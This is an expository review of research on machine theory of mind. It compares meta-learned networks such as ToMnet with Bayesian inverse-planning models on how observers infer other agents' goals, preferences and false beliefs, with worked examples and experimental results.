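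Rabinowitz and colleagues ran their mixture test with five past moves and report that the network learned to expect two kinds of policy and adapted its inferences accordingly. They point out that it was learning about two types with many different members, not just two agents.

The task is easy, however. Because the agents ignore the maze, a tally of how often each action occurred is a sufficient statistic, and with at most ten moves there are only 3,003 possible tallies. ToMnet trained on 640,000 examples, so it might have learned good answers for the common tallies more or less one by one. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, the embedding did separate agents by these tallies. They regard the result as unsurprising given earlier work on meta-learning, and present it as showing that the first step in reasoning about other agents is an inference problem.

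### Comparing the computations

Two programs can give the same answers through different computations, so Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) compared both the behaviour and the internal computations of meta-trained networks with those of exact Bayesian programs. They used 14 tasks with known optimal solutions, each lasting 20 steps, and trained ten networks on each.

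Ten of the tasks were prediction tasks. Three used the Dirichlet problem just described, but with three outcomes instead of five. The other seven involved coin tosses and numbers drawn from Gaussian or exponential distributions. The remaining four were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The player has to balance learning about the machines against using the one that looks better so far.

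For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues summed the divergence between the network's predictions and the exact ones over all 20 steps, then averaged the total over 500 sequences. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian programs. The ten networks differed early in training and then converged on the same behaviour, as the derivation predicts.

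Mikulik and colleagues compare computations using the notion of simulation from computer science. One program simulates another if every internal state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that the same inputs lead to matching states and the same outputs. With neural networks the match can only be approximate, so they trained a small additional network on 500 sequences to translate the states of one program into states of the other. They then used 500 further sequences to measure how accurate the translated states were and whether those states led to the right outputs.

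The Bayesian programs simulated the trained networks very well, but some networks didn't reproduce the Bayesian program's outputs accurately. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than the task requires. A Bayesian program represents the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same state, two heads and one tail, while a network may have a separate state for each. Translating from the network to the Bayesian program is then easy, because both states become the same count, but that count can't be translated back into two different states.

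Some of these measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well into Bayesian ones. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large network with random weights gives nearly every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. In the trained networks, two to four dimensions, the same number as the Bayesian statistics, accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation in states, but the figure was already 93 to 98 per cent before training. The agreement between outputs is more convincing, because a network has to learn how to use the information in its state.

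Another experiment by Mikulik and colleagues supports the claim about memory. They trained networks whose only record of the past was a window of recent observations. These networks did much worse when the window was short. On some tasks, including the Dirichlet ones, a window as long as the whole sequence almost completely restored their performance.

### Agents that change

So far we have assumed that an agent's way of behaving stays the same. But if a customer buys from the far stall ten days in a row and then from the near one for three days, an observer has to work out whether the customer's taste has changed or the three days were chance variation.

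Genewein and colleagues studied the same problem with sequences of zeros and ones, divided into segments that each have a fixed probability of a one. The predictor's input doesn't mark where segments end. Within a segment, the exact Bayesian probability that the next symbol is a one, under their prior, is (number of ones + ½) / (number of symbols + 1). If the customer's taste never changed, the probability of another visit to the far stall is therefore 10.5 / 14 = 0.75. If it definitely changed three days ago, only the last three visits count, and the probability is 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13.

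A Bayesian predictor averages over every way of dividing the sequence that its prior allows, giving more weight to divisions that fit the sequence better. Its predictions depend on how often changes usually happen, which the network has to learn from the population of agents.

Genewein and colleagues used two patterns of change for which exact algorithms exist. In one, the sequence has an even chance of changing at its midpoint, and if it does, the same rule applies to each half. In the other, a change can happen at any time but becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted. They trained five kinds of network, including simple recurrent networks and transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They trained each kind from ten different starting points on sequences of 256 symbols, then tested the networks on 10,000 new sequences.

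On the first pattern, the best run of each kind of network came close to the exact algorithm, with the simplest recurrent network slightly behind. On the second, every network matched it almost perfectly from every starting point. Genewein and colleagues also included sequences with changes at regular intervals. The networks learned to anticipate these changes and did as well as a program that was given their locations.

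The networks' mistakes also show what they had learned about the timing of changes. Genewein and colleagues gave one network trained on the midpoint pattern a sequence of 512 symbols with no changes. Its predictions fell furthest short of the exact algorithm's around symbol 128, the midpoint of its training sequences, and again around symbol 384. When they tested networks trained on this pattern on segments of random length, the networks that had fitted the pattern best seemed to be the least robust. Closely approximating Bayesian inference is optimal for the training population but can be a disadvantage when the population changes.

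These results make it plausible that an observer could learn to track agents whose goals change, if its training population contained such agents, but they do not demonstrate it. Genewein and colleagues used only binary outcomes and four patterns of change, and they describe the extension to richer data as speculative. Richer data are harder to test because the comparison needs a known Bayesian answer. ToMnet has the same limitation, and Rabinowitz and colleagues compared it with exact inference only for the random agents. No simple formula describes the neural agents' behaviour, so the case for Bayesian inference there rests on the general derivation and on the results in these simpler problems.

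### Prediction without a list of types

The derivation determines what an ideal network outputs but barely constrains how the network computes it. After two moves to the left, a network trained on the mixture could store the weight of 0.79 for the α = 0.01 type and average the types' predictions, as in the worked example. It could also compute the prediction of 0.84 directly from the tally of moves, with the same log loss and no internal quantity that represents a type.

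The division into types is partly the researcher's choice. An equal mixture of α = 0.01 and α = 3 agents could equally be described as one type with some very repetitive members and some less repetitive ones. Both descriptions give every sequence of moves the same probability, so they lead to the same posterior predictive distribution. Testing the predictions alone therefore can't show which description, if either, corresponds to something in the network.

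An observer can sometimes predict an agent's behavior accurately without identifying its type. Ortega and colleagues note that Bayesian predictions converge on the true probabilities as observations accumulate, even though the posterior may not settle on one hypothesis. If two types always behave alike in the situations the observer sees, it cannot tell them apart. For example, ToMnet's blind agents behave the same whichever object they nominally prefer. The loss rewards a network for preserving any difference that affects what the agents do next, but not for representing the blind agents' preferences.

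## The case that agent types and false beliefs can be discovered from behaviour

Predictions alone can't show whether a network sorts agents into types, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also examined the character embedding. Two numbers had been enough to separate the planners by preferred object. With the neural agents, however, a network limited to two numbers trained poorly, and with eight numbers it was hard to see any structure in the embedding. They suggest this was probably because the prediction net was fairly deep and nothing in training pushed the network to compress the embedding or to keep separate facts apart.

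### Charging for information

They then added a variational information bottleneck, a technique that makes a network pay for the information it stores. The character net no longer produces eight exact numbers. For each dimension it produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the prediction net receives a random draw from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution they define. The loss gains an extra term:

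L_bottleneck = β × D_KL(q(e_char | past episodes) ‖ p(e_char))

Here q is the distribution that the character net produces for this agent, and p is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The designers fix p in advance and use it for every agent. Although p is called a prior, it is a tool for compression, separate from the learned prior over agents. The weight β rises from 0 to 0.01 over 500,000 updates. The mental state embedding has the same kind of bottleneck.

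For a single dimension, the divergence is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The divergence is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, but then the draw carries no information about the agent. Suppose the network separates two groups of agents by placing one at −2 and the other at +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The divergence is 2.32, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.023. Storing the distinction reduces the total loss only if it lowers the prediction losses by more than that. Preferences easily meet this condition. In the ablations, which had no bottleneck, adding the character net to the mental state net lowered the loss for the object consumed by 0.16.

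With the bottleneck, the embeddings of the test agents became easy to interpret. Two dimensions separated the three agent types, and two others separated the preferred objects. The remaining four matched the fixed prior for every agent, so the network had stopped using them. The embeddings of blind agents also matched the prior in the two preference dimensions, because their behaviour reveals no preference.

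The network received no type labels, so it must have learned these distinctions from behaviour. But the same behaviour produced no visible structure without the bottleneck, so the result also depended partly on the pressure to compress, an inductive bias the designers chose. The evidence consists of plots that the researchers coloured by type and preferred object, with no figures for how well the network predicted with the bottleneck.

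Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, trained a variant of ToMnet to predict the movements of 54 simulated cars from their throttle, brakes and steering. When they plotted the embeddings in three dimensions, SUVs and track cars each formed a cluster, but sports cars did not. They think this is because SUVs are extremely heavy and track cars extremely light, while sports cars are a broad class with no such extreme. A familiar category may be missing from an embedding if its members don't behave alike.

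### The wall followers

Rabinowitz and colleagues had built the three types and four preferences into the population, but the network also picked up a distinction they did not know about. The sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters in the embedding. To find the difference, the researchers gave the prediction net the average embedding of each cluster and compared the policies it predicted in the same mazes. It predicted that agents in one cluster would explore anticlockwise and agents in the other clockwise. These directions correspond to keeping the right or left hand on the wall, two classic ways of exploring a maze without memory.

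The explanation is plausible because an agent that can't remember where it has been needs a rule that depends only on what it sees now, and following a wall is such a rule. The two versions are mirror images and should work about equally well in random mazes, so the random starting weights may determine which one an agent learns.

This is the best evidence that an observer can discover agent types, because nobody had labelled the two groups or knew to look for them. But the test set contained only ten independently trained networks of this type. The comparison also relies on ToMnet's predicted policies, with no separate count of which way the agents actually turned. The network produced the clusters, but people had to work out what they meant. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest using such networks for "machine anthropology", the search for unknown structure in the behaviour of natural or artificial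 populations.

### Agents that can be wrong

An agent's type and preferences stay the same from one episode to the next, but its beliefs can change within an episode and can be false. To produce false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the other four objects in the maze a one in ten chance of instantly swapping places at random whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees only two squares in each direction, so it notices a swap only if something within that range changes.

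If the whole swap happens outside the window, the agent receives the same input as it would have without a swap, so its memory and next action are also the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat this as the signature of a false belief. An agent can hold such a belief without being certain. These agents had trained in mazes with swaps, and an ideal agent would give an object's old location a probability of at least 0.9 after reaching the subgoal. The agents had also learned to correct their course later if the object had moved.

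In the first tests, ToMnet trained on 40 sighted agents with memory and then predicted the behaviour of another 40. Its input included every swap, so to predict well it had to ignore information that the agent lacked.

#### The hand-made test

Rabinowitz and colleagues first built a grid version of the Sally-Anne test by hand. An agent that prefers blue sees the blue object, and the researchers then force it along a path to the subgoal. If there is no swap, its best next move is left, back towards the blue object. By lengthening the path, they moved the subgoal further from the object. They then measured how much a swap reduced the probability of moving left:

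Δ = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap)

If a swap lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, Δ is 75 per cent. For the real agents, Δ was large when the blue object's original location was within two squares, and zero when it was further away. ToMnet's predictions showed the same pattern.

The short paths are an important control, because an observer that always predicted a return to the old location would fail on them. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) explains that the original test has a similar control, in which experimenters also ask where the marble really is, to check that a child's correct answer about Sally was not luck.

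#### All swap events

A single hand-made scenario could be a special case. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore let the test agents run through randomly generated mazes until they reached the subgoal, and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. For each one they compared the agent's next-action probabilities with a swap, *p*, and without one, *q*. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

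D_JS = ½ × D_KL(p ‖ m) + ½ × D_KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the swap makes no difference and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). The ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence can become very large when one of the distributions gives an outcome almost no probability.

Swaps within two squares of an agent often changed its next action, while swaps out of view did not. ToMnet's predictions were also more sensitive to nearby swaps, but it overestimated the effect of swaps outside the agent's field of view. Every agent in this population had the same field of view, so an exact Bayesian observer would have predicted that those swaps had no effect on the next action. ToMnet also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change where the agent went later in the episode.

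#### Agents with different fields of view

The next population contained agents with windows from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares. ToMnet received no information about an agent's window and had to infer it from past behaviour. The difference between near and distant swaps grew, and the predictions reflected that an agent with a small window misses swaps that an agent with a large one would see. In a mixed population, a somewhat soft boundary can be correct, because an observer that is unsure how far an agent sees should average over the possibilities.

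#### Training without swaps

Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised by a control experiment. They trained ToMnet on the same agents in mazes without swaps, then tested it on mazes with swaps, and got qualitatively identical results. They conclude that a representational theory of mind, which treats agents as acting on their own picture of the world, can arise simply from observing competent agents. They describe the architecture as very straightforward and do not credit it for the result.

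Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin rebuilt ToMnet as ToMnet-N (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*). They attribute its success on a false-belief test mainly to patterns it recognised from training, about 10 per cent of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. The control for the original ToMnet is a good reply to this criticism, because its training included no such scenarios. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin also give no accuracy figures, and their network lacks the mental state net, the part of ToMnet that follows the current episode.

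### Predicting what agents would report

So far ToMnet had predicted only behaviour, which reveals a belief only when the agent acts on it. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained the agents to report their beliefs as well. At every step, an agent reported the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares, and the probability that it was absent. The agents were trained against the objects' true locations, so they learned to report their best estimates. The reports draw on the same memory as the agents' actions, though they don't cause those actions.

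ToMnet then learned to predict these reports, with an additional loss:

L_belief = −Σₒ Σ_s bₒ(s) × log b̂ₒ(s)

Here bₒ(s) is the probability that the agent reports for object *o* at location *s*, and b̂ₒ(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it. ToMnet's input still consisted only of mazes and actions. ToMnet predicted that a visible swap would change an agent's report and that an unseen swap would not. It also captured the longer range over which agents with 9 by 9 windows update their beliefs, though again with a soft boundary. Training it without swaps made no qualitative difference either.

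With a bottleneck, the character embedding used two dimensions for an agent's field of view and three for its preferred object, although it barely separated 7 by 7 fields of view from 9 by 9 ones. The embeddings for the four preferences formed the corners of a rough tetrahedron, arranged the same way for every size of field of view. The network had therefore learned to store what an agent wants separately from how far it can see.

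Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale in its present form. Training requires access to other agents' beliefs, and people provide much less of this information than the simulated agents did. They suggest that an observer might learn from its own mental states instead, although such data could be biased and noisy. An observer also cannot predict another agent's beliefs about every aspect of the world, so it would need a way to work out particular beliefs on demand.

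### Would a rule about distance be enough?

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns against assuming that anything that passes a Sally-Anne task can attribute false beliefs and therefore has a theory of mind. Similarly, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a network could solve ToMnet's false-belief task using the positions of things in the maze and the distances between them, though they don't claim that ToMnet did so. They compare the problem to a long dispute about chimpanzees. A subordinate chimpanzee competing with a dominant one behaves as if it knows what the other can see, but it may be responding to simpler cues.

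The simplest such rule for ToMnet is "distant changes do not affect the next action". Mao and colleagues note that the distance between the agent and its target varied in the grid test. The agent's window is a square centred on it, so an object far enough away is always out of sight, and distance and visibility therefore change together.

Aru and colleagues don't discuss ToMnet's results individually, and neither they nor Rabinowitz and colleagues tested how well a distance rule fits ToMnet's predictions. The answers in this table therefore come from analysing the experiments' design, not from experimental findings.

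| Result | Would the distance rule produce it? |
|---|---|
| Only nearby swaps affect the next action, in both tests | Yes |
| The visibility boundary is soft | Yes, if the effect of a change fades with distance |
| Results are the same without swaps in training | Yes |
| The range depends on the agent's field of view | Only if the network infers a range for each agent |
| Unseen swaps change later behaviour | No, because the rule covers only the next action |
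| Unseen swaps leave belief reports unchanged | No, because the rule covers only actions |

The control without swaps is weaker evidence that the network understands belief than it first appears. Even in ordinary mazes, agents do not react to distant objects they have never seen. A network could learn from this alone that distant parts of the maze rarely affect the next move, and it would then predict that a distant swap has little effect the first time it encountered one.

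The rule is incomplete even for the hand-made test, because it doesn't specify which way the agent will go. To predict a return to the blue object's old location after a swap, a network needs a record of where the object used to be. But Δ measures only the relative change, so it is zero both for a network that gives the return a probability of 0.9 with or without a swap and for one that gives it 0.3 both times. The test therefore doesn't show that ToMnet kept such a record.

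ToMnet had to do more to predict agents with different fields of view. From a few past episodes, it had to estimate how far away something can be before a particular agent stops responding to it, then apply that estimate to a new maze. A sceptic could still call this a reaction range rather than a field of view, and nothing in these mazes distinguishes the two.

To get the later corrections right, ToMnet had to predict that a swap the agent didn't see would affect its route only later. It could have done this by predicting that the agent would walk to the old location, find the wrong object there and look elsewhere, or, more crudely, that the agent would carry on for a while and then end up at its preferred object's new location. The divergence measures how much a swap changes the predicted route, so it doesn't show whether ToMnet predicted the wasted trip.

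The belief reports are the hardest result for the rule to explain. After an unseen swap, nothing in the current state shows where the blue object used to be. A network that still predicts the old location must be using earlier steps of the episode, which is strong evidence that ToMnet can track what the agent has seen separately from what is now true. But ToMnet learned to do this from the agents' own reports, so the result shows that behaviour contains enough information to predict beliefs once a network has examples of them, not that a network trained only to predict behaviour represents beliefs.

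It is therefore plausible but unproven that a representational theory of mind arises from observation alone. A better test would separate distance from visibility, for example with walls that block the agent's view. An object two squares away could then be hidden while another was visible six squares away down a corridor. A network using the distance rule would predict that only a change to the near object affects the agent's next action, while a network that models what the agent can see would predict that only a change to the far object does. Aru and colleagues also recommend looking inside the network. Researchers could train a simple classifier to find where a network encodes another agent's mental state, then remove that part. If the network still passed the test, it probably used a shortcut or didn't need that part.

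### When the observer can't see everything

In all these experiments, ToMnet's input included the whole maze, which Rabinowitz and colleagues list as a limitation. People often have to work out what someone else knows that they do not, and the experiments did not test this.

In their work on memory-augmented observers, Nguyen and colleagues call the swap test simple and propose a harder one with several adjoining rooms. The observer sees only the room the agent is in. When the agent leaves a room, the light goes off and the observer can't see what happens there, such as someone swapping the keys. To judge whether the agent has a false belief, the observer has to remember what each room looked like on the last visit. Nguyen and colleagues report that a memory of past events helps most on demanding false-belief tasks of this kind. They designed the test to tax memory, but it could also help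 with the question of distance, because its agents see only a small square in front of them and an object directly behind an agent is close but out of sight.

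## The case for building in a model of rational planning

ToMnet learned its own rule from examples, so it is uncertain whether it tracks what an agent can see or only how far away things are. Researchers in the Bayesian tradition instead build the rule into the observer. In their models, walls block an agent's view, the agent forms beliefs from what it has seen, and it acts rationally on those beliefs. They argue that people understand one another through such a causal model, and they hope to give machines the same ability.

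Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare understanding actions to vision. A graphics program computes an image from a description of a scene, and vision works backwards from the image to the scene. Similarly, a planning program computes actions from goals and beliefs, so an observer can work backwards from the actions to infer them. The planning program relies on a principle of rationality, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Because the principle is abstract, it yields predictions about new situations without many earlier observations. A planning program can compute the way around a new wall from the layout alone, whereas ToMnet learned how agents get around walls from millions of examples.

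Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that even young children reason like this. On their account, people assume that an agent estimates the utility of each plan,

utility = reward − cost

and pursues the plan with the highest utility, or does nothing if every plan costs more than it brings in. In one of their experiments, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Simply counting the choices gives a tie. But suppose that crackers are worth 5 to the puppet, cookies are worth 4, and each step costs 1. If both are three steps away, crackers win by 2 to 1. If the cookies are only one step away, they win by 3 to 2. A puppet that prefers crackers could therefore make both choices, while one that preferred cookies should have taken them both times. Five-year-olds concluded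 that the puppet preferred crackers.

Children can also use someone's known preferences to work out how hard an action is for them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues introduced one puppet that liked crackers more than cookies and another that liked both equally, then put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one. Both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

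Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that this is a theory of how people think others act, not of how those others actually act. They compare it to intuitive physics, which oversimplifies the physical world but works well enough in everyday life. The theory could therefore be right about human observers even where it predicts behaviour badly.

### The noisy-rational rule

A perfectly efficient agent would never waste a step, so a single wasted step would rule out every goal the observer had considered. Models of inverse planning therefore usually assume that agents are noisy-rational, meaning that they favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones. The probability of action *a* in state *s*, for an agent with goal *g*, is proportional to exp(βQ):

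P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q, the value of the action, is the agent's expected gain minus its costs if it takes that action and then continues efficiently. The parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β increases it approaches a perfect planner.

Suppose a customer stands between stalls A and B and can step towards either. Let β be 1. If the customer wants A, a step towards A is worth 2 more than a step towards B, and if the customer wants B, the reverse is true. Then

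P(step towards A | wants A) = e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

P(step towards A | wants B) = 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.12

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one step towards A raises its posterior probability to 0.88. A second step towards A again multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and raises the posterior to 0.98. If the customer steps back towards B instead, the two steps cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.5.

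Averaging over the two goals gives the posterior predictive. After one step towards A, the probability of another is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

How much the onlooker learns from a step depends on β and on what else the customer could have done. The first step would raise the posterior for A to only 0.73 if β were 0.5, but to 0.998 if β were 3. A step that serves both goals equally well has the same probability under each, so it doesn't change the posterior.

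### How well the models match people's judgements

The 2009 paper begins with a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation. The first assumes a single fixed goal and treats odd moves as noise, the second lets the goal change along the way, and the third allows a subgoal before the final goal. The team also tested a simple heading rule, which assumes that the agent wants whatever it last moved towards.

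In their first experiment, 16 people watched an agent move through a small maze with three marked goals and judged, partway through, which one it was heading for. The changing-goal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match. The heading rule did almost as well, at 0.96.

The predictions of the changing-goal model and the heading rule differed mainly in mazes where the wall had a gap. An agent that walked around the wall had taken an efficient route to goal A but ignored a shortcut to goal B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the agent's latest moves fitted both. The changing-goal model matched this pattern, while the heading rule gave the goals about equal ratings because it doesn't use earlier moves.

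In a later experiment, the subgoal model did best. Twenty-three people watched an agent travel to a goal up to four times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. If the agent had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, they expected it to do so again. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with theirs at 0.96. Adapted versions of the changing-goal model and the heading rule both reached only 0.54, and the fixed-goal model's correlation was close to zero.

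The experiments are good evidence that people consider whole paths and alternative routes. They are weaker evidence for any particular prior over goals, because the changing-goal model best matched people's judgments of an agent's current or past goals, while the subgoal model best matched their predictions of its next route.

#### The food-truck study

These models assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so it could never have a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped that assumption in the food-truck study mentioned in the introduction. Three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots on a campus. A student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot,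 then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

Most people infer that he likes Mexican food best and hoped to find a Mexican truck behind the building, even though no such truck appears in the scene. If he had liked Korean food best, the walk would have been pointless, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have stayed.

The model reaches the same conclusion by combining desires with beliefs. For a single action *A*, it computes

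P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

Read from the right, the formula starts with a prior over the agent's initial beliefs B₀, its desires D and the situation S. The model then works out what the agent would see, V, by tracing lines of sight from its position, so a truck behind a wall is invisible to the agent however close it is. The agent updates its beliefs from B₀ to B₁ by Bayes' rule and chooses an action by the noisy-rational rule. The full model repeats these steps along the whole path.

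In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had initially believed was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only the agent's path and inferred where three food carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared their model with two simplified versions of it and with a rule based on motion cues, such as "the agent wants what it moves towards". They fitted each model's parameters on some scenes and tested it on others. The correlations with people's average judgements were as follows.

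| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue rule predicted belief ratings as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. The rule also needed ten fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 different ones in the second. The cart experiment is better evidence for their view. People were not asked about the agent's mental states, but the models that left out beliefs or costs fitted their answers much less well.

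Baker and colleagues created 78 scenes for the first experiment but left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the fits don't show what people infer from irrational behaviour. The models were also tested on matching human judgements about animated agents, while ToMnet was tested on predicting what agents did, and an observer could succeed at one task and fail at the other.

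#### Deciding when to watch

An explicit list of hypotheses also helps in deciding whether an agent is worth watching. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, designed a game in which a player must find which of several wizards holds an amulet. On each turn, the player can take a step or watch another character, who usually knows the answer but may be after a different treasure. Their model runs inverse planning on the character, simulates what it would do next under each hypothesis, and works out how many steps that information would save.

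Suppose that the player would need ten steps on average if it acted now. If it watched for two turns first, it would then need six more steps under one hypothesis, to which it gives a probability of 0.88, and twelve more under another, to which it gives 0.12. Counting each turn of watching as one step, watching first would take 0.88 × 8 + 0.12 × 14 = 8.72 steps on average, so it is better than acting now.

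Across four experiments, the model's predictions correlated with how long people watched at 0.90 to 0.95. In the simplest, the correlation was 0.94 for the full model, 0.66 for a version that weighed costs without inferring goals or beliefs, and 0.06 for one that inferred them without weighing costs. The calculation requires a separate weight for each hypothesis, which a network trained only to predict actions may not have.

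### Learning about an agent from eight trials

Most of these models judge each scene separately. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) added a way to carry information about an agent from one scene to the next. The benchmark adapts experiments on infants. An observer watches eight trials, usually of one agent, and then judges whether the behaviour in a ninth is plausible. The paper's model has variables at several levels.

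| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| Population | Priors over preferences and over β, the same for every agent |
| Agent | The probability that the agent will seek each object, and its own β |
| Trial | Which agent is present, where it starts, its goal and its policy |
| Time step | The agent's action, the resulting state and what the observer sees |

The prior over preferences is a Dirichlet distribution with every α equal to 1, so the observer initially treats each object as equally likely to be the agent's favorite. With two objects, the update works as it did for the coin tosses, so if the agent has sought the blue one in all eight trials, the probability that it will do so again is 0.9. The model rarely observes a goal directly, so it weights this update by how probable each goal is, given the path. If a barrier blocks access to the blue object, the model removes that option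 and rescales the remaining probabilities, so it predicts that the agent will go for the red one.

The model infers how rational the agent is in the same way, by computing how probable the agent's moves would be under each of five values of β, from 0.2 to 0.8. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose β is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and each trial offers a choice between a direct route and a detour whose utility is 2 lower. An agent with β = 0.8 takes the direct route with probability 0.83, and one with β = 0.2 does so with probability 0.60. If the agent takes the direct route in all eight trials, the posterior probability that β = 0.8 is about 93 per cent. If it takes the detour every time, that probability is about 0.1 per cent.

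A detour in the ninth trial then has a probability of 0.18 for the efficient agent and 0.40 for the inefficient one. The model can therefore rate the same path as surprising for one agent and ordinary for another, much as infants get used to an agent's habits. It calculates plausibility from how much the last trial changes its estimates of the agent's goal and β, and from how improbable the observations were. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the benchmark's tasks.

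The model learns about individuals but not about the population. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the top-level priors by hand, and the model treats agents as independent, so watching a hundred efficient agents does not change its predictions about the next one. In ToMnet's training, by contrast, the population of random agents determined how quickly each network drew conclusions. A designer could also treat α as unknown and estimate it from many agents. The model could then learn how strong preferences usually are, but the designer would still have decided that agents have preferences and a β.

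### Objections and replies

One objection is that inverse planning takes too much computation. The observer has to solve a planning problem for every combination of goals and beliefs it considers. In the cart experiment, that meant a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and each initial belief the agent could hold. Baker and colleagues concede that optimal planning with incomplete information is intractable in general, but point out that approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. They also say their theory describes which inference people make and leaves open how the brain makes it. For example, people might settle on the agent's desires first and then use them to infer its beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues save time by planning only from the squares an agent visited and the squares next to them.

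These replies are convincing for small grids. For larger problems, Baker and colleagues suggest that deep networks could learn to approximate the inference quickly, which is amortised inference. The two approaches are compatible on this point, and the disagreement is over whether the network should approximate a model that somebody has specified.

A second difficulty is the work of specifying the model. The 2009 models started with the agent's cost function and the effects of its moves. Baker and colleagues defend this by arguing that people plausibly bring the same background knowledge to the task, though they say future research should test this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned the benchmark's continuous scenes into a grid, wrote out the rules for keys and locks, and read the agents' positions from data files rather than from images. They call this upfront work the main limitation of such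 models and say it grows as environments become more realistic and goals more complex. But the model needs little or no training, and its variables have clear meanings. A researcher who gets a strange prediction can check whether the model has the wrong goal or the wrong β, while the character embedding allows no such direct check.

The hardest objection to answer is that many agents aren't noisy-rational. Baker and colleagues note that psychology experiments often find that people fail to maximise expected utility. They reply that people may plan well when they walk towards food, which is an ancient kind of problem, and that observers may wrongly assume the same rationality elsewhere. This could explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so striking. If so, the theory can still describe how people judge others, but an artificial observer that makes the same mistaken assumption will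 still make bad predictions.

The rule can represent unreliable agents but not consistently odd ones. With two actions and a β of zero or more, it never gives the worse action a probability above one half. If an agent like ToMnet's wall followers follows the right-hand wall away from its goal at every junction, an observer that has noticed the habit can predict each turn perfectly. Fitting a noisy-rational model with the correct goal would lower β to zero, so the model would give each turn a probability of one half.

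The designer can add subgoals or false beliefs to the model, so that it can explain some apparent mistakes as sensible plans. But with enough subgoals a model can explain any path, and the same behaviour can come from unusual rewards pursued well or ordinary rewards pursued badly. A Bayesian model can limit the first problem by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, as the 2009 subgoal model did.

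### Learning parts of the model

Some recent work keeps the inference explicit but lets a trained network supply the parts that a designer would otherwise write. In *AutoToM* (2025), Zhang and colleagues use a large language model to propose which variables matter in a problem, such as a goal or a belief, and to estimate the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. If the answer remains too uncertain, the program adds another variable or uses more of the agent's history. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on five theory-of-mind benchmarks. The designer has much less to specify, but the answers now depend on the language model's assumptions about how people behave.

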